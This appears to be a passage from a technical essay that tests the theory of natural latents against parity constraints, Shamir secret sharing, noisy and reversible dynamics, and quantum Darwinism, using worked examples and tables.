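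Bits under an exact parity constraint have no private noise, so X′ equals X. As a latent, the full string has zero mediation error. Its strong redundancy error, I(Λ;X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ), is the information that the other bits add about the latent once one bit is known. This error is n − 2 bits for a string of n bits, or 1 bit for a string of three.

This number also limits how small the errors of any other latent can be. Let the mediation error ε_med be the total correlation that remains among the parts given the latent, and let ε_red be the largest of the strong redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if a latent with these errors exists for three parts, the redundancy error of X′ is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. For three parity bits, 9ε_med + 7ε_red must therefore be at least 1 bit, so no latent can have both errors below 1/16 of a bit.

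For parity, a direct calculation gives a much sharper limit. Write I for the information that the latent gives about the whole string, and Iᵢ for the information it gives about bit i alone. Any two bits are independent, so I₁ + I₂ can't exceed I, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Adding the three inequalities gives

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≤ 3I/2.

The mediation error is 1 − (I₁ + I₂ + I₃) + I, which is therefore at least 1 − I/2. The redundancy error for bit i is I − Iᵢ. Averaged over the three bits it is at least I/2, and the largest can't be smaller than the average. So

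ε_med + ε_red ≥ 1.

A constant latent has errors of 1 and 0, and the full string has errors of 0 and 1. Both lie on this limit, so no other latent improves on the trade-off between them.

The same steps for n bits give ε_med + ε_red/(n − 2) ≥ 1. The full string's redundancy error grows as n − 2, while the constant's errors stay at 1 and 0. The coefficients 9 and 7 therefore can't carry over unchanged to many parts. With twelve bits, X′ has a redundancy error of 10, but those coefficients would limit it to 9 when applied to the constant's errors.

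In the approximate version of the theory, the result depends on how much error the analyst tolerates. For a thousand bits under a parity constraint, the constant has an error of 1 bit, in a system with 999 bits of entropy. An analyst who tolerates an error of that size will treat the bits as independent and miss the constraint. Under a stricter tolerance, the definition implies that no natural latent exists.

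Results about approximate latents need careful checking. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed to prove that if two parts contain nearly the same information about a latent, one can redraw the latent from either part without greatly increasing the errors. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof, as well as counterexamples showing that the new error can be arbitrarily many times larger than the old ones. The failed theorem was a step towards showing that every approximate natural latent has a counterpart that the parts nearly determine. Lorell has since obtained a computer-checked proof of that larger result for two parts. The limit for three parity bits depends only on the independence of each pair, so it needs neither theorem.

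### Two chunks have a natural latent, and three do not

Two parts have an exact natural latent only if both contain a specific piece of information that accounts for all the dependence between them. Two halves of the string always meet this condition, but individual parity bits don't when n is 3 or more.

If ten bits with an even number of ones are split into a left and a right half of five, the two halves have the same parity, so anyone who sees one half knows the parity of the other. Given that parity, each half is equally likely to be any of the 16 five-bit patterns that have it, regardless of the other half. The parity of either half is therefore an exact natural latent carrying 1 bit. It meets the strict definition better than the temperature of a gas does, and it has the same guarantee of translation between agents who model the two halves.

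If the string is now cut into three chunks, any two of them are independent, so again only a constant is redundant in the strong sense. A mediator has to determine the parity of all three chunks, by the same argument as for single bits. This takes 2 bits, so there is no longer a natural latent. Weak redundancy returns the list of chunk parities, which can be computed from any two chunks. With k chunks it returns k − 1 bits, so the size of this "abstraction" depends on how many chunks the analyst chooses.

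The table compares parity with independent bits and exact copies, for n ≥ 3. Each entry is information about the system in bits, so 0 means that only a constant qualifies.

| Definition | Independent bits | Copies of one bit | Parity constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that every single bit determines | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Least that a mediator carries | 0 | 1 | n − 1 |
| Natural latent, strong redundancy | 0 | 1 | None exists |
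| Natural latent, weak redundancy | 0 | 1 | n − 1 |
| Kept after resampling one bit at a time | 0 | 1 | n − 1 |
| Kept after resampling two bits at a time | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kept after resampling all bits at once | 0 | 1 | n − 1 |
| Natural latent of two chunks | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Natural latent of three chunks, strong redundancy | 0 | 1 | None exists |

All the definitions agree about the independent bits and the copies. Only parity separates them.

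The natural latent depends on which bits go in each chunk as well as on the number of chunks. There are 511 ways to divide ten bits into two groups, and each gives a different natural latent. One person might compare the left half with the right half, while another compares the odd-numbered positions with the even-numbered ones. Each finds an exact natural latent, but the two latents are independent. A die's bias doesn't depend on the division in this way, since any 500 of the rolls give roughly the same estimate of it.

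The two chunks must also together include every bit. Any nine of the bits are independent, so two chunks that leave out even one bit share no information. By contrast, one can learn the temperature of a gas from a small part of it.

Erik and colleagues raise this dependence on the choice of variables as a general criticism of the theory. They consider two particles that are either both to the right of some point or both to the left of it. The two positions share information about the side. But physicists could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles, and these two variables share no information. They say that no good theory exists for finding the right variables, and they consider it very speculative that most practical problems come with an obviously right choice. They mention grouping variables together as a trivial way to change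 what is redundant, but for parity the grouping alone determines whether a natural latent exists and which one it is.

### Parity that persists through time

A choice of parts like this one was the central issue in a forum discussion about parity. The discussion began under Wentworth's essay *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* The essay suggests that natural concepts track quantities that do not depend on a few unknown details. Most functions do depend on them. If someone picks a random yes-or-no function of a million bits and learns all but 50 of the input bits, the output is still almost as uncertain as a fair coin toss. Most predictions about a chaotic gas become hopeless for a similar reason, because they come to depend on ever finer details of the initial state. Energy is an exception because the gas conserves it.

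A commenter responded with the example of parity, a conserved quantity that is as sensitive as possible. In a long row of fair coins, a random set of coins turns over at every tick. The set always contains an even number of coins, so the parity of the row never changes. The probability of a particular change halves with each additional coin it turns over, so about a third of the coins turn over per tick. The commenter and another participant were each right about a different part of the example. The commenter said that parity, despite being conserved, fails both conditions for a natural latent, and the other participant replied that it does exactly what energy does.

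The commenter took the parts to be the individual coins at one moment. The row can be even or odd, so at any moment the coins are independent and a constant is already an exact natural latent. Using the parity as the latent raises the mediation error from 0 to 1 bit, because given the parity, all the coins but one determine the last. The parity also fails even the weak form of the redundancy condition, because leaving out one coin removes all information about it. Energy passes this test, since leaving out one molecule barely affects an estimate of the total.

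Now let the parts be the complete row at the start and the complete row T ticks later. Each row determines the parity exactly, so strict redundancy holds. Mediation holds approximately, but only after several ticks. After one tick about two thirds of the coins are unchanged, and in a row of a million coins the two states share around 82,000 bits besides the parity. The participant who defended parity first claimed that this remainder was negligible per coin in a long row, then withdrew the claim. But the correlation between a coin's first and latest states shrinks by a factor of three with every tick, and the remainder eventually shrinks by a factor of nine per tick. It is about 12 bits after five ticks and less than a thousandth of a bit after ten. From then on, parity is a natural latent to an excellent approximation.

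Wentworth and Lorell describe this general pattern. If a system's dynamics conserve one component of its state and thoroughly scramble another, the conserved component should be an approximate natural latent between an early and a late state. Adding a third moment doesn't break this, unlike adding a third chunk of a string, because every complete row contains the same parity. The parity of the coins is synergistic across space but redundant across time, although an observer has to read every coin at each moment compared to use that redundancy.

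The example also fits an older result that Wentworth introduced in *The Telephone Theorem*. The theorem's slogan is that information is completely lost unless it is perfectly conserved.

Erik and colleagues prove a formal version for a sequence of states X₀, X₁, X₂, ... in which each state depends on earlier ones only through the state just before it. For every t, there is a summary fₜ(Xₜ) that contains all the information Xₜ has about X₀, and these summaries converge to a single variable as t grows. The proof starts from the mutual information between X₀ and Xₜ, which never increases with t and is never negative, so it must level off. After that, almost no information is lost at each step, which forces successive summaries to agree. In the row of coins, the mutual information levels off at 1 bit, and the limiting summary is the parity.

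The theorem describes an infinite limit, and Erik and colleagues object that most useful abstractions belong to finite distances. A small change to the coin example supports their objection. Suppose that one tick in a million turns over an odd number of coins. In the infinite limit, all information about the starting state is lost, including its parity, and the theorem returns nothing. But after a thousand ticks the current parity still gives 0.99 bits about the original parity, long after the individual coins have stopped giving information about their starting positions.

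Parity can behave very differently when it is transmitted locally. Suppose each person in the line flips a coin and whispers to the next whether the number of heads so far is even or odd. The second person's whisper is independent of the first person's coin, because the second coin randomises the parity. No information travels down the line, so the telephone theorem returns a constant. Resampling one variable at a time, however, preserves every coin and every whisper. The whispers before and after a coin determine it, and each whisper follows from the previous one and the speaker's coin. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* argues that anything that reaches distant variables must survive resampling. The converse is false, because in this example information survives resampling without reaching distant variables.

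### The bias of a die and its exact tally

Parity also appears in one of the theory's standard examples. Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over a thousand rolls. The arithmetic is easier for a thousand flips of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In this case, mediation holds exactly and weak redundancy nearly holds, since leaving out one flip loses only about 0.0007 bits of information about the bias.

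The exact number of heads fails both conditions, even though it contains everything that the flips reveal about the bias. Someone who knows this number and 999 of the flips can work out the last one, so the flips are dependent given that number, with a mediation error of about 4.9 bits. And 999 flips leave the number of heads uncertain by one, because the missing flip may or may not be a head. This uncertainty averages 0.72 bits, roughly a thousand times the corresponding loss for the bias.

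Suppose a coin lands heads 612 times in a thousand flips. A second batch of a thousand would usually give a number within about 20 or 30 of that, so both batches show that the coin lands heads around six times in ten. But we can't infer the last digit of the first tally from the second batch. In binary, that digit is the parity of the flips, which is 0 for an even number of heads and 1 for an odd number.

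Wentworth and Lorell consider a coarser summary of a thousand flips of the coin, the median, meaning the side that came up more often. They calculate that knowing a second batch of a thousand flips leaves an average uncertainty of just 0.058 bits about the first batch's median. Most of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, where the majority could go either way. The second batch leaves almost the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the first batch's parity. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* counts a variable as approximately determined when its remaining entropy is close to zero, so the second batch approximately determines the first batch's median but not its parity.

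The bias works as a latent because the flips do not determine it exactly. A thousand flips leave an uncertainty of one or two percentage points, so the bias contains no detail that depends on a single flip. Replacing it with the exact observed frequency would add such detail, because the extra digits come from the particular flips and the last digit changes whenever any one flip does.

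## What does secret sharing show about thresholds and chunks?

Copies and parity constraints are two ends of a range in how many bits a person needs to work out the rest. Any one of ten copies is enough to know the repeated bit, while under a parity constraint a person needs nine of the ten bits to know the whole string. Cryptographers have designed schemes for every threshold in between, because they often want to store information so that a chosen number of people can read it together but any smaller number can't.

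### Backups, silverfish and eleven scientists

Karnin, Greene and Hellman (1983), in *On Secret Sharing Systems*, consider someone who wants to back up a secret key in several safe deposit boxes. A copy in every box protects the key against silverfish, which eat punch cards, since one surviving copy is enough. But a thief then has to open only one box to get the key.

XOR sharing has the opposite strengths. To share a one-bit secret, the owner puts a random bit in every box except the last, and in the last box puts the XOR of the secret and all the random bits. The XOR of the bits in all the boxes is then the secret. *Secret Sharing Schemes* (Kalai, 2024) gives a short proof that any smaller set of boxes reveals nothing about it. The owner could have filled any other box last and produced the same distribution, so whichever box is missing, the others contain independent random bits. The thief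 now needs every box, but the owner loses the key if the contents of any one box are destroyed.

If the secret is a fair coin toss, the n shares are independent fair bits and the secret is their parity bit, so nothing in the shares indicates that they hold a secret.

Many uses call for an intermediate threshold. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With ordinary locks, each group of five must lack the key to some lock, and each of the other six scientists must have that key. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of scientists.

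### A line modulo 11

Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree at most k − 1. The dealer makes the secret the polynomial's value at x = 0, chooses the other coefficients at random, and gives each person the polynomial's value at a different non-zero x. Any k people can reconstruct the polynomial and calculate the secret.

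The arithmetic is modulo a prime, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Suppose the prime is 11, the secret is 7, and any two people should be able to recover it. The dealer draws a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. Its values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 10, 13, 16 and 19, which wrap around to give the four shares 10, 2, 5 and 8.

Ann has the share 10 at x = 1, and Ben has the share 8 at x = 4. From Ann's share to Ben's, the line changes by 8 − 10 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11. That change takes three steps, so the slope is 3, and the value at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7.

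Ann alone learns nothing. For every possible secret, exactly one line passes through her point:

| If the secret is | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the slope is | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| and Ben's share is | 7 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The dealer drew the slope uniformly from 0 to 10, so Ann's share fits all eleven secrets equally well. The same argument works for any k, because each candidate secret, together with k − 1 shares, fits exactly one polynomial.

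The dealer must allow a slope of zero, or Ann could rule out a secret of 10. The numbers must also wrap around, because with ordinary non-negative whole numbers, a share of 3 at x = 1 would show that the secret was no more than 3. The prime must be larger than the number of people because each person needs a different non-zero x.

### The same polynomial as an error-correcting code

Engineers had been using polynomials in almost the same way since 1960. In a Reed-Solomon code, the sender turns a message into a polynomial and transmits its values at many points, so the receiver can recover the message even if some values go missing. *On sharing secrets and Reed-Solomon codes* points out the close relationship between these codes and Shamir's scheme, and uses their decoding methods to extend the scheme.

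Those methods can also correct false shares. If someone changes the third share in the example from 5 to 6, the other three still lie on a line, and no other line passes through three of the four points. Kalai notes that, in general, n people can recover the secret as long as fewer than (n − k + 1)/2 of the shares are wrong. With a parity constraint, by contrast, one wrong bit gives the wrong answer.

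So the shares are redundant in an engineer's sense, although no share carries information about any other. The measures of correlation reflect both facts. If the secret is uniformly random and k is less than n, any k shares are independent and determine the rest. In units of one share's entropy, the total correlation is then n − k and the dual total correlation is k. Here are the values for ten shares.

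| Shares needed | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies) | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 (like a parity constraint) | 1 | 9 | −8 |
| 10 (like XOR sharing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of two, the O-information is strongly positive even though every pair of shares is independent.

For any threshold from 2 to n − 1, single shares behave like single parity bits. They have no natural latent under strong redundancy, and weak redundancy returns the whole polynomial.

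Neither condition returns the secret by itself, and no condition on the shares alone could, because the secret is just a share that nobody received. Karnin and colleagues treat it as piece number zero, alongside the pieces that the trustees hold. In the example, the value at x = 0 is related to the four shares in the same way as the unused values at x = 5 or x = 6, and only the dealer's intention makes it the secret.

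### Chunks that reach the threshold

Now suppose Ann holds the shares at x = 1 and x = 2, and Ben holds those at x = 3 and x = 4. Each can work out the entire line. The line fixes all four shares, so once it is known, Ann's pair and Ben's pair have no further information in common. The line is therefore an exact natural latent between the two chunks. It contains 6.92 bits, half for the secret and half for the slope.

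The secret alone doesn't qualify, because it fails mediation. It is redundant in the strict sense, since Ann and Ben can each work it out. But someone who knows only that the secret is 7 still has eleven possible slopes to consider, and Ann's shares would reveal the slope of Ben's. The chunks therefore still share 3.46 bits given the secret. With a threshold of k and a prime p, they still share (k − 1) log₂ p bits.

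The theorem behind Wentworth and Lorell's translation guarantee implies that a natural latent is both the largest redundant latent and the smallest mediator, and that any two natural latents over the same parts carry the same information. Here the natural latent is the polynomial. The dealer includes the slope only to hide the secret, but under the theory the slope is as much a part of the abstraction as the secret is.

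As a latent, the polynomial is much more robust to the choice of chunks than the parity of half a string. It stays the same however many chunks there are and whichever shares go into each, provided that every chunk holds at least k shares. Different ways of halving a parity-constrained string give different latents, and dividing it into three chunks leaves no latent.

The proviso must hold for every part, though. Shamir suggests giving a company's president three values of the polynomial, each vice-president two and each executive one, so that with a threshold of three the president can sign cheques alone. If three people each hold three values, the polynomial is an exact natural latent over their holdings. If an executive joins them as a fourth part, no natural latent exists, because the executive's single value doesn't determine the polynomial, and anything less than the polynomial leaves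 the other three people's holdings dependent on one another.

Chunks below the threshold can have a natural latent that misses the secret entirely. Let the threshold be three, so the polynomial f is a parabola, and give Ann and Ben two shares each as before. Any parabola satisfies

f(1) − 3f(2) = f(4) − 3f(3).

Ann can compute the left side and Ben the right side, and this number accounts for all the dependence between their shares, so it is an exact natural latent. But two shares reveal nothing about the secret, so neither does this number, even though Ann and Ben could find the secret by pooling their shares.

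### Recognising a dog from 2% of its atoms

In the discussion about recognising a dog from its atoms, Wentworth suggested a condition between strong and weak redundancy. If most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog, then perhaps the distribution of the atoms given "dog" must break up into some simple form, with an error that shrinks with the required percentage.

Wentworth added that XOR tricks defeat the simple version of this, because one can encode information so that any 2% of the variables reveal it and any smaller set reveals nothing. But Wentworth believed that such constructions need variables with exponentially large entropy, and hoped that a reasonable limit on the size of each variable would exclude them.

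The obvious XOR construction does need enormous variables. Kalai describes it as a first attempt at a threshold scheme. It XOR-shares the secret separately within every group of k people. For eleven scientists and a threshold of six, each scientist gets 252 pieces, the same as the number of keys. For a million people and a threshold of 20,000, the number of pieces per person has more than 42,000 digits.

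Shamir's scheme does the same job with about 20 bits per share. A million shares need a prime above a million, such as 1,000,003, which makes each share 19.93 bits. Any 20,000 shares reveal the secret, while any 19,999 reveal nothing about it. This is not much entropy for an atom, since specifying its position in a box divided into a hundred steps along each axis already takes up to 20 bits.

The secret also fails the test in the way Wentworth feared. Given the secret, the shares still have a total correlation of about 19.5 million bits. Under Wentworth's proposal, lowering the threshold from 2% to 0.2% should reduce this error, but the error rises to 19.9 million bits.

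Any 2% of the shares also determine the polynomial, and the polynomial does make the shares independent, so a defender could reply that it is the latent to test, rather than the secret. But the polynomial contains about 400,000 bits, which is the entire joint entropy of the million shares, so using it as the latent would be like having a concept of "dog" that specified the exact state of every atom.

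### How small can the shares be?

A stricter limit on entropy would exclude this particular scheme. Karnin and colleagues show that, in general, a share can't have less entropy than the secret. Someone with k − 1 shares knows nothing about the secret, and one more share reveals all of it, so that share must contain at least as much information as the secret.

This is uninformative when the secret is a single bit, such as whether the animal is a dog. *Threshold Secret Sharing Requires a Linear-Size Alphabet* (Bogdanov, Guo and Komargodski, 2020) proves that every share then needs at least log₂(k + 1) bits, for any threshold k strictly between 1 and n. The paper combines this with an unpublished bound of log₂(n − k + 2) bits that Joe Kilian and Noam Nisan found in 1990. For a million shares and a threshold of 20,000, the bounds are 14.3 and 19.9 bits. Shamir's 19.93 bits is therefore almost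 the minimum, and a limit of 19 bits per variable would rule out an exact threshold of 20,000.

But recognising a dog doesn't need an exact threshold. Suppose 1% of the variables must reveal nothing and 2% must reveal everything, while samples in between may reveal something. A generalisation of the Kilian-Nisan bound then requires only 6.6 bits per variable for a million variables. This hardly changes as the number of variables grows, because it depends on the percentages.

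Allowing tiny errors removes even that requirement. *Secret Sharing with Binary Shares* (Lin, Cheraghchi and colleagues, 2018) constructs schemes in which every share is one bit. For any two fractions, if the number of shares is large enough, samples below the smaller fraction reveal essentially nothing about the secret, and samples above the larger one recover it with a negligible chance of failure. The secret can have almost as many bits as the difference between the two sample sizes, so with fractions of 1% and 2%, it can approach one bit for every hundred shares.

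Their secrecy comes from a *randomness extractor*, a function whose output looks uniformly random to an observer with only partial knowledge of the input string. The dealer picks at random among the strings that the extractor maps to the secret. Someone who sees a small part of the chosen string is uncertain enough about the rest that the output still looks random. No useful limit on entropy can fix the 2% condition, because a variable that varies at all can hardly be simpler than a bit.

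Large shares may be unavoidable when the rule about who can read the secret is irregular. Williamson (2026), in *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling*, divides the participants into three equal classes, two of ordinary members and one of helpers. Each helper pairs up the ordinary members in a different way, and a group can read the secret only if it includes a helper and at least one member of each of that helper's pairs. Some share must then have at least n/6 times the entropy of the secret. This lower bound grows only linearly with n, while the best known scheme for arbitrary rules has shares of size 2^0.585n, according to *Secret Sharing on Superconcentrator* (2023). Nobody has proved that any rule requires exponentially large shares. A cap on entropy thus excludes some complicated rules about particular groups, but not the simple percentages in Wentworth's example.

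One could instead limit how hard the information is to read. Circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates can't compute the parity of a long string unless they are enormous, so requiring a simple reader would exclude parity, but it would not exclude secret sharing. *A Nearly Optimal Lower Bound on the Approximate Degree of AC⁰* (2017) gives a scheme with one-bit shares in which a simple circuit of this kind computes the secret correctly about three times in four from all n shares. Yet any group of fewer than roughly n^(1−δ) shares reveals nothing about the secret, where δ can be any positive constant.

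### Interchangeable parts

Symmetry does rule out the trick. In Shamir's scheme each share has its own role, because the share at x = 3 satisfies different equations from the share at x = 4. If the parts are instead bits, and shuffling them never changes their joint distribution, then only the number of 1s matters. A random sample gives a rough estimate of that number, and the estimate improves gradually as the sample grows.

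In *Approximate degree, secret sharing, and concentration phenomena*, Bogdanov, Mande and colleagues (2019) proved that this makes sharp thresholds impossible for samples of up to 1/64 of the bits. They contrast it with binary linear codes, which can hide a bit perfectly from every group of k shares and reveal it completely to some group of k + 1. In *Symmetric Bounded Indistinguishability*, Williamson (2026) extended the result to samples of any fraction less than all of the bits. If two symmetric distributions over a million bits look identical in every sample of 10,000, Williamson's bound implies that no test on 20,000 bits can tell them apart with an advantage greater than one in 10^300. A weaker version allows the smaller samples to differ very slightly. Parity is also symmetric, but no 2% sample reveals it, so it still fails Wentworth's condition.

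For interchangeable bits, anything recognisable from 2% of the parts must leave some trace in 1% of them. Wentworth's limit on entropy is still needed, because symmetry alone does not rule out a sharp threshold. Shamir's scheme becomes perfectly symmetric if the dealer writes each person's x on their share and hands the shares out in random order. Each share is then about 40 bits, and the threshold is as sharp as before. A repaired condition would have to exclude parts with distinct, coordinated roles, including parts whose labels let others work out their roles.

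Atoms in a dog do carry such labels, since each has a position. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* handles Shamir's shares by bundling together the groups that reveal the same secret. It objects to any test based on a random sample of sufficient size, because an observer needs far fewer atoms from one connected region that includes a strand of DNA than from points scattered all over the body. If that is right, the parts of a dog are not interchangeable either, and a condition that assumes interchangeable parts would exclude both the dog and the secret.

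A less drastic repair would be to require that information about the latent build up gradually, so that half the sample always gives a substantial part of what the full sample gives. A thousand flips of a biased coin meet this requirement, since 500 flips give a fairly good estimate of the bias. Shamir's secret doesn't, because a sample of exactly the threshold number of shares reveals the secret while half of that sample reveals nothing. But the requirement still wouldn't guarantee mediation. If every part of a system contains copies of the same two independent bits, any sample fully reveals the first bit, but the parts remain dependent through the second even when the first is known.

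## Is parity-type structure rare in physics?

In Shamir's scheme, a dealer deliberately constructs the shares. If parity and similar structures appeared only where someone had built them, a theory of abstraction could ignore them outside cryptography with little loss. Two facts about physics suggest that they should be rare. Forces act among a few things at a time, and noise destroys a parity much faster than it destroys a set of copies. But the details of an isolated gas never disappear, and they end up in relations among so many molecules that no small group of molecules reveals anything about them.

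### Forces among a few things at a time

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) asked how neural networks with a few million parameters can classify images when an arbitrary classification rule would be far too large to store. Part of their answer is that physics generates only a very special kind of data.

They describe a system by its Hamiltonian, which gives the energy of each configuration. For a probability distribution p(x), they use

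H(x) = −ln p(x),

so that likely configurations have low energy, and they write H as a polynomial. For n bits it can have 2ⁿ terms, one for each group of bits. In physics the terms usually stop at a degree between 2 and 4, meaning that no term multiplies more than four variables together. The standard model of particle physics has degree 4. For 100 bits, stopping there leaves about 4 million terms out of 10³⁰.

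Locality and symmetry remove most of the remaining parameters. Lin and colleagues give the example of a microphone measuring air pressure at successive moments. With 1,000 moments, a Hamiltonian of degree 2 has 501,501 parameters. If only neighbouring moments interact, about 2,000 remain, and if the same rule also applies at every moment, 3 remain.

A parity constraint is at the opposite extreme. Let s = +1 stand for a 0 and s = −1 for a 1. The product of all the s values is then +1 for an even string and −1 for an odd one, and a slightly noisy constraint has the Hamiltonian

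H = −J s₁s₂…sₙ + constant,

where a larger J makes odd strings rarer. This is a single term of degree n, and nothing of lower degree will do, because the only lower-degree Hamiltonian that makes every n − 1 bits look like fair coin flips is the one for n independent coins. A direct parity constraint on a thousand bits would therefore take a force that acts on a thousand things at once, and physicists know of no such force.

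The argument has a gap, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge. If a simple Hamiltonian generates the data and someone then discards some of the variables, the rest can have a complicated distribution. A binary adder shows how easily this produces parity. Take four bits with the energy

H = K(x + y − z − 2a)².

Multiplying out the square gives products of at most two bits, so the degree is only 2. The energy is zero when z is the last binary digit of x + y and a is the carry, and positive otherwise. If K is large, the system is almost always in one of its four zero-energy states, and in those states x, y and z satisfy a parity constraint when a is ignored. If adders are chained so that each one's z is an input to the next, forces between pairs of nearby bits can impose a parity constraint on a string of any length.

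*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) makes a related objection. The functions that matter recognise dog-sized objects from pixels, and these functions need not have a low degree. Many features of human vision, for example, rely on higher-order statistics. So a limit on the fundamental forces doesn't carry over to the variables people observe.

### What noise does to parity

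Each adder in a long line will sometimes make a mistake, and the mistakes accumulate. Suppose that each of n bits flips independently with probability p. The parity survives if the number of flips is even. In the ±1 notation, each bit multiplies the product by −1 with probability p and by +1 otherwise, which is 1 − 2p on average. The flips are independent, so the averages multiply, and the correlation between the old parity and the new one is

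(1 − 2p)ⁿ.

With p = 1%, the correlation is 0.13 for 100 bits, so the new parity matches the old one 57% of the time. For 1,000 bits the correlation is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and an experimenter would need more than 10¹⁷ strings to notice any difference from chance.

Copied bits, by contrast, become more reliable as the number of copies grows. If each copy of a bit is wrong 1% of the time, a majority vote over three copies is wrong 0.03% of the time, and a vote over five is wrong about once in 100,000 times. If 40% of the copies flip, a vote over a thousand of them fails about once in ten billion times. Extra parts destroy a parity, just as they failed to protect the noisy parity constraint under resampling.

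This is a strong reason to expect large parity constraints to be rare in ordinary, noisy surroundings. But the formula assumes that bits flip independently. A disturbance that always flips two bits together never changes the parity, however long the string. The commenter stipulated this property for the row of coins that preserved its parity through time. Electrons in a superconductor come close to having it because they form pairs.

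### Where an isolated gas keeps its information

Noise comes from outside a system. In an idealised gas of billiard balls in a sealed box, each later state could have come from only one earlier state, so the gas loses no information. In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth describes an observer of such a gas who at first knows the leading digits of each ball's position and almost nothing about the digits far behind them. Collisions mix the two, so the observer later still knows a great deal about the leading and trailing digits in combination, but very little about either on their own. Wentworth compares this to learning that two hidden coins match.

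Suppose each of 100 coins independently shows heads 90% of the time, so each has 0.47 bits of entropy and together they have 47. Someone repeatedly picks two coins at random and turns over the first if the second shows tails. Repeating a step undoes it, so the process is reversible and the joint entropy stays at 47 bits. After a few thousand steps, each coin's face depends on the parity of about half the coins' original faces, so it is heads almost exactly half the time. The separate entropies now add up to 100 bits, so the total correlation has risen from 0 to 53 bits, even though almost any group of ten coins looks like ten independent fair coins.

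The 53 bits take the form of parity constraints. If we run the steps backwards, each original coin is the parity of about 50 of the final ones. The original coin showed heads 90% of the time, so that group of final coins has an even number of tails 90% of the time. There are a hundred such noisy constraints, and combining them in pairs gives 4,950 more, each of which holds 82% of the time.

An observer who didn't follow the steps has about 10³⁰ groups of coins to choose from, and nearly all of them show nothing detectable. If outside noise then flips each coin with a probability of 1%, the rules that held 90% of the time hold only 65% of the time.

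Physicists use the same reasoning to reconcile reversible laws with rising entropy. In an isolated gas, the entropy calculated by treating each particle separately rises, while the joint entropy stays the same. The difference is total correlation. A gas that has reached an even temperature therefore contains a vast amount of information that exists only in large groups of molecules and that nobody can read in practice.

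### How much does a fragment reveal?

Quantum physicists have studied how much of an environment an observer needs to examine to learn about an object. Blume-Kohout and Zurek's *Quantum Darwinism* starts from the fact that most observation is indirect. A reader sees a page by catching some of the light reflected from it, and another reader can catch different light and agree about the text. According to quantum Darwinism, facts become objective in this way when the environment contains many separate copies of them.

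They test for copies with a *partial-information plot*, which shows the average mutual information between an object and a random fragment of its environment against the size of the fragment. Quantum mutual information uses the same formula as the ordinary version, but with quantum entropies. Two quantum systems can be *entangled*, or correlated more strongly than any ordinary pair, so a single qubit (the quantum counterpart of a bit) can share up to 2 bits with its environment.

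The plots have three basic shapes. If each part of the environment adds its own small contribution, the curve is roughly a straight line. If the information is redundant, the curve rises steeply to a long plateau at 1 bit, then rises to 2 bits only at the very end. If the information is stored jointly in many parts, the curve stays near zero until the fragment is almost half the environment, then climbs rapidly to almost 2 bits.

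The table compares two quantum states of one qubit and a 16-qubit environment with an ordinary bit stored as the parity of 16 others. The random state is drawn uniformly from all possible quantum states, and its values come from a formula for average entropy that Blume-Kohout and Zurek use.

| Parts examined, out of 16 | Perfect copies | Typical random state | Ordinary parity bit |
|---|---|---|---|
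| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.93 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 |

Blume-Kohout and Zurek compare the random state to a bit stored in a parity, but note that recovering the information from a parity requires every bit, while recovering it from a random state requires only a little more than half the environment. The random state is therefore closer to Shamir's scheme with a threshold of one half. They point out that, for the same reason, a random state is a nearly optimal error-correcting code against lost qubits.

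As the environment grows, states without this behaviour become a vanishing fraction of all possible states. If the universe evolved into random states, nobody could find out where a chair was without capturing about half of everything that had interacted with it. People can locate chairs with much less, so Blume-Kohout and Zurek conclude that the universe does not evolve into random states. They don't find this very surprising, since the universe is not in thermal equilibrium. *Decoherence* is the process in which an environment becomes correlated with an object and suppresses its quantum behaviour. In simple models of decoherence, each part of the environment interacts with the object and not with the other parts. This produces copies of information about the object, and their number grows in proportion to the size of the environment.

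The division into parts matters here, as it did for parity bits. Blume-Kohout and Zurek note that if we could divide the environment however we liked, we could make every state in which the object is entangled with it look like a set of copies. They therefore assume a fixed division, usually one based on location. Such a choice is easier to justify in physics than for a bare string of bits, because an observer can catch the light that reaches one place much more easily than some combination of light from everywhere.

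### Copies that form and then disappear

Copying and mixing can happen in the same system at different times. In *The rise and fall of redundancy in decoherence and quantum Darwinism*, Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak (2012) simulated a qubit surrounded by 16 spins, each also a two-state quantum system. The qubit acted on the spins about a hundred times more strongly than they acted on one another.

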